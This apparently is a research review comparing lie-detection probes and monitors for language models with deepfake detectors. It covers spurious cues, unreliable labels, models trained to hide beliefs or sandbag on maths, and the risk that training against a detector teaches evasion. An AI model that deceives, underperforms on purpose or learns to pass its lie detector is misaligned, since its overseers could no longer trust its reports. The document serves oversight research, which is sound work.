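Other results are more encouraging. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies had an average AUC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. A detector built on Qwen models also worked on two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. This is similar to testing a deepfake detector on a new generator. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters and found that they did better on the more capable models. This is good news if the trend continues, but they measured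 it only on prompted lies.

### Clues that merely accompany lies

Probes can learn shortcuts, as deepfake detectors do. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, a model would say no as the assistant and yes as a conspiracy theorist. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

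They ran three kinds of test:

- Each reply followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could then succeed by telling the two prompts apart, without any information about truth.
- True and false replies both followed the character's prompt, which removed that clue.
- The prompt asked for answers in square brackets, and the correct answer broke this rule. For 7 + 6, the replies were "(13)" and "[11]".

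The results below are AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B. One of the probes, from Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025), had the largest training set in the comparison, with nearly 130,000 replies.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
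| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means that a probe mostly gave higher dishonesty scores to true replies than to false ones. Developers train models to be honest, so a dishonest reply usually breaks a rule. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that many probes had learned to detect rule-breaking instead of dishonesty, which a huge training set didn't prevent.

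Their own probe was trained on simple facts, including cases where the model is told to give the wrong answer, so following instructions no longer went together with telling the truth. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. TwinD's developers matched their real and fake frames for a similar reason. But other misleading clues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the did-you-lie probe scored almost perfectly on the rule-breaking test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when true and false replies followed the same prompt.

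*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that adding fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to the usual training examples substantially changed which lies probes could detect, while more complex probes helped only in some cases. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, and there is no obvious reason why a probe for false statements would detect that.

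### Why true labels are hard to get

A deepfake researcher can make a thousand fakes in an afternoon and know that every one is fake. Nobody can produce examples of deception with the same certainty, because whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model believes and is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, regard this as the main obstacle to progress. They count a model as believing something to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour.

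Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators, but it probably isn't reasoning about what they will think. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to react to the name. A detector of planned deception might be right not to flag this model, but the benchmark would count that as a miss.

Role-play is harder to classify. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret agent whose facility may have had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply, the agent snaps to attention and gives his word that everything is safe. The benchmark would label this dishonest, but the model seems to be writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written prompts like these, its answer was often an AI safety researcher.

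Even a plainly false reply may not be a lie, because the prompt may have changed what the model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a common rule that labels a reply a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. This assumes that the model still believes the right answer under the new prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie.

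Some labels may also be wrong because of errors in an answer key, which one part of Liars' Bench uses for questions about hazardous science. Cooney and colleagues used a model to recheck the key, and its answers differed from the key's for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. They are unsure how much this affects published results. If a third of the supposed lies were honest, even a perfect detector would seem to miss a third of all lies, and its measured balanced accuracy would be about 0.83.

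Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) trained probes without labels by having them give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on simple facts, the probes were right only 50–57% of the time, usually because they had learned which sentences contained a negation.

Cooney and colleagues instead looked for independent evidence of the hidden beliefs in their 13 models. They kept only replies where the model's written reasoning showed the belief, and also set tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. The models trained to assume a gender did so in 60% of these tasks when built on the older base model and 78% when built on the newer one. On 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. This is better evidence than they found for most earlier models of this kind, but it is partly circular,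 because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that somebody can already detect in some setting. Collections of deepfakes similarly leave out the fakes that fool everyone.

### Turning activations into text

A supervisor can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. When Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the reasoning and replies of their trained models, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above the other detectors. But the test favoured this method, because they had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. On prompted lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning in this way, GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 0.53.

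Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this as one reason methods that inspect activations have become more urgent.

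Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that translates activations into ordinary text, which people can read without first deciding what kind of lie to look for. According to Lindsey, such tools now support monitors that Anthropic uses, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A readable translation can still be wrong, and there is no original text to compare it with.

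### The argument from deepfakes to oversight

The record of deepfake detection suggests an argument about AI oversight in general:

1. Detectors fail on unfamiliar fakes.
2. People who oversee AI also train their detectors on known failures.
3. Future failures will be unfamiliar.
4. So oversight will fail in the same way.

Lie detectors and deepfake detectors are usually less accurate on unfamiliar cases, but they don't always fail, and the size of the drop varies enormously. Many detectors did no better than guessing, but TwinD still did well on new generators, as did von Klinski and colleagues' probe on characters absent from its training data. A high score on familiar cases is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and a detector's designers often don't know which clue it is using.

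Probes are trained on known failures, but a lot of oversight works differently. Lean's kernel doesn't learn from examples of false proofs, and a curl maintainer can run code that triggers a bug without having seen that bug before. Deepfake detectors usually have to judge where a file came from without a certificate, which a forger has no reason to provide. An overseer can refuse work that lacks a proof, a test or the raw data, and can use these to check the work without deciding whether the model is honest.

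This reply doesn't help with the claims that lie detectors are meant to check. Nobody knows what certificate could support a model's claim that it has no hidden goal. A supervisor who wants to rely on that claim is in much the same position as someone examining an unsigned photograph.

The important failures will probably be unfamiliar. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that people can train a probe only on statements they can label, but want to use it on statements whose truth they don't know. A probe that had learned to recognise statements that are "true and commonly believed" could fit every label in training, then fail where common belief is wrong. More capable models may also deceive in ways that today's models can't.

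An overseer has far more information and tools than a fact-checker who receives one file from an unknown program. The overseer can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of the situation, read the activations and train a new probe for each new model. Ball and colleagues' proof about the limits of filters concerns filters outside the model, so it doesn't rule out detection by someone who can inspect the model's internals. Developers can also have one team build models with hidden behaviour and another team try to find it, as Cooney and colleagues recommend, so that detectors are tested on some unfamiliar failures before those failures cause harm.

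Control over the model also brings a danger, because a developer can unintentionally train a model against its own lie detector, whereas a deepfake forger has to seek out a detector to practise against. If the developer rewards replies that the detector accepts, the model may become more honest or may only get better at passing the detector, much as training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing. Cundy and Gleave found both outcomes in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. The developer can keep one detector out of training, but using that detector's scores to choose which model to release brings back some of the pressure to evade detection.

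Overseers of language models lack true labels, which leaves them worse off than deepfake researchers in one respect. Chandra and colleagues could discover that deepfake detectors had failed because people had established by other means which files were fake. A developer may never learn that a probe missed a lie. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet test whether detectors work on strategic deception, not that they will fail. This seems a stronger objection than the comparison with deepfakes, because it would apply even to a detector that works.

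How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues think it is plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, but they consider detectors that can support confident claims about what a model believes far out of reach.

Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, which it would deny having. A probe catches 5% of such lies and has a 1% false alarm rate. If it raises no alarm when the model denies having a hidden goal, the chance falls only to about 19%. To bring it below 5%, a probe would have to catch at least 79% of these lies, and the supervisor would need good evidence that it does so for this kind of lie. An alarm from the first probe would raise the chance from 20% to about 56%. That is far from proof, but it is a good reason to investigate, which the supervisor can do by experimenting on the model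 itself.
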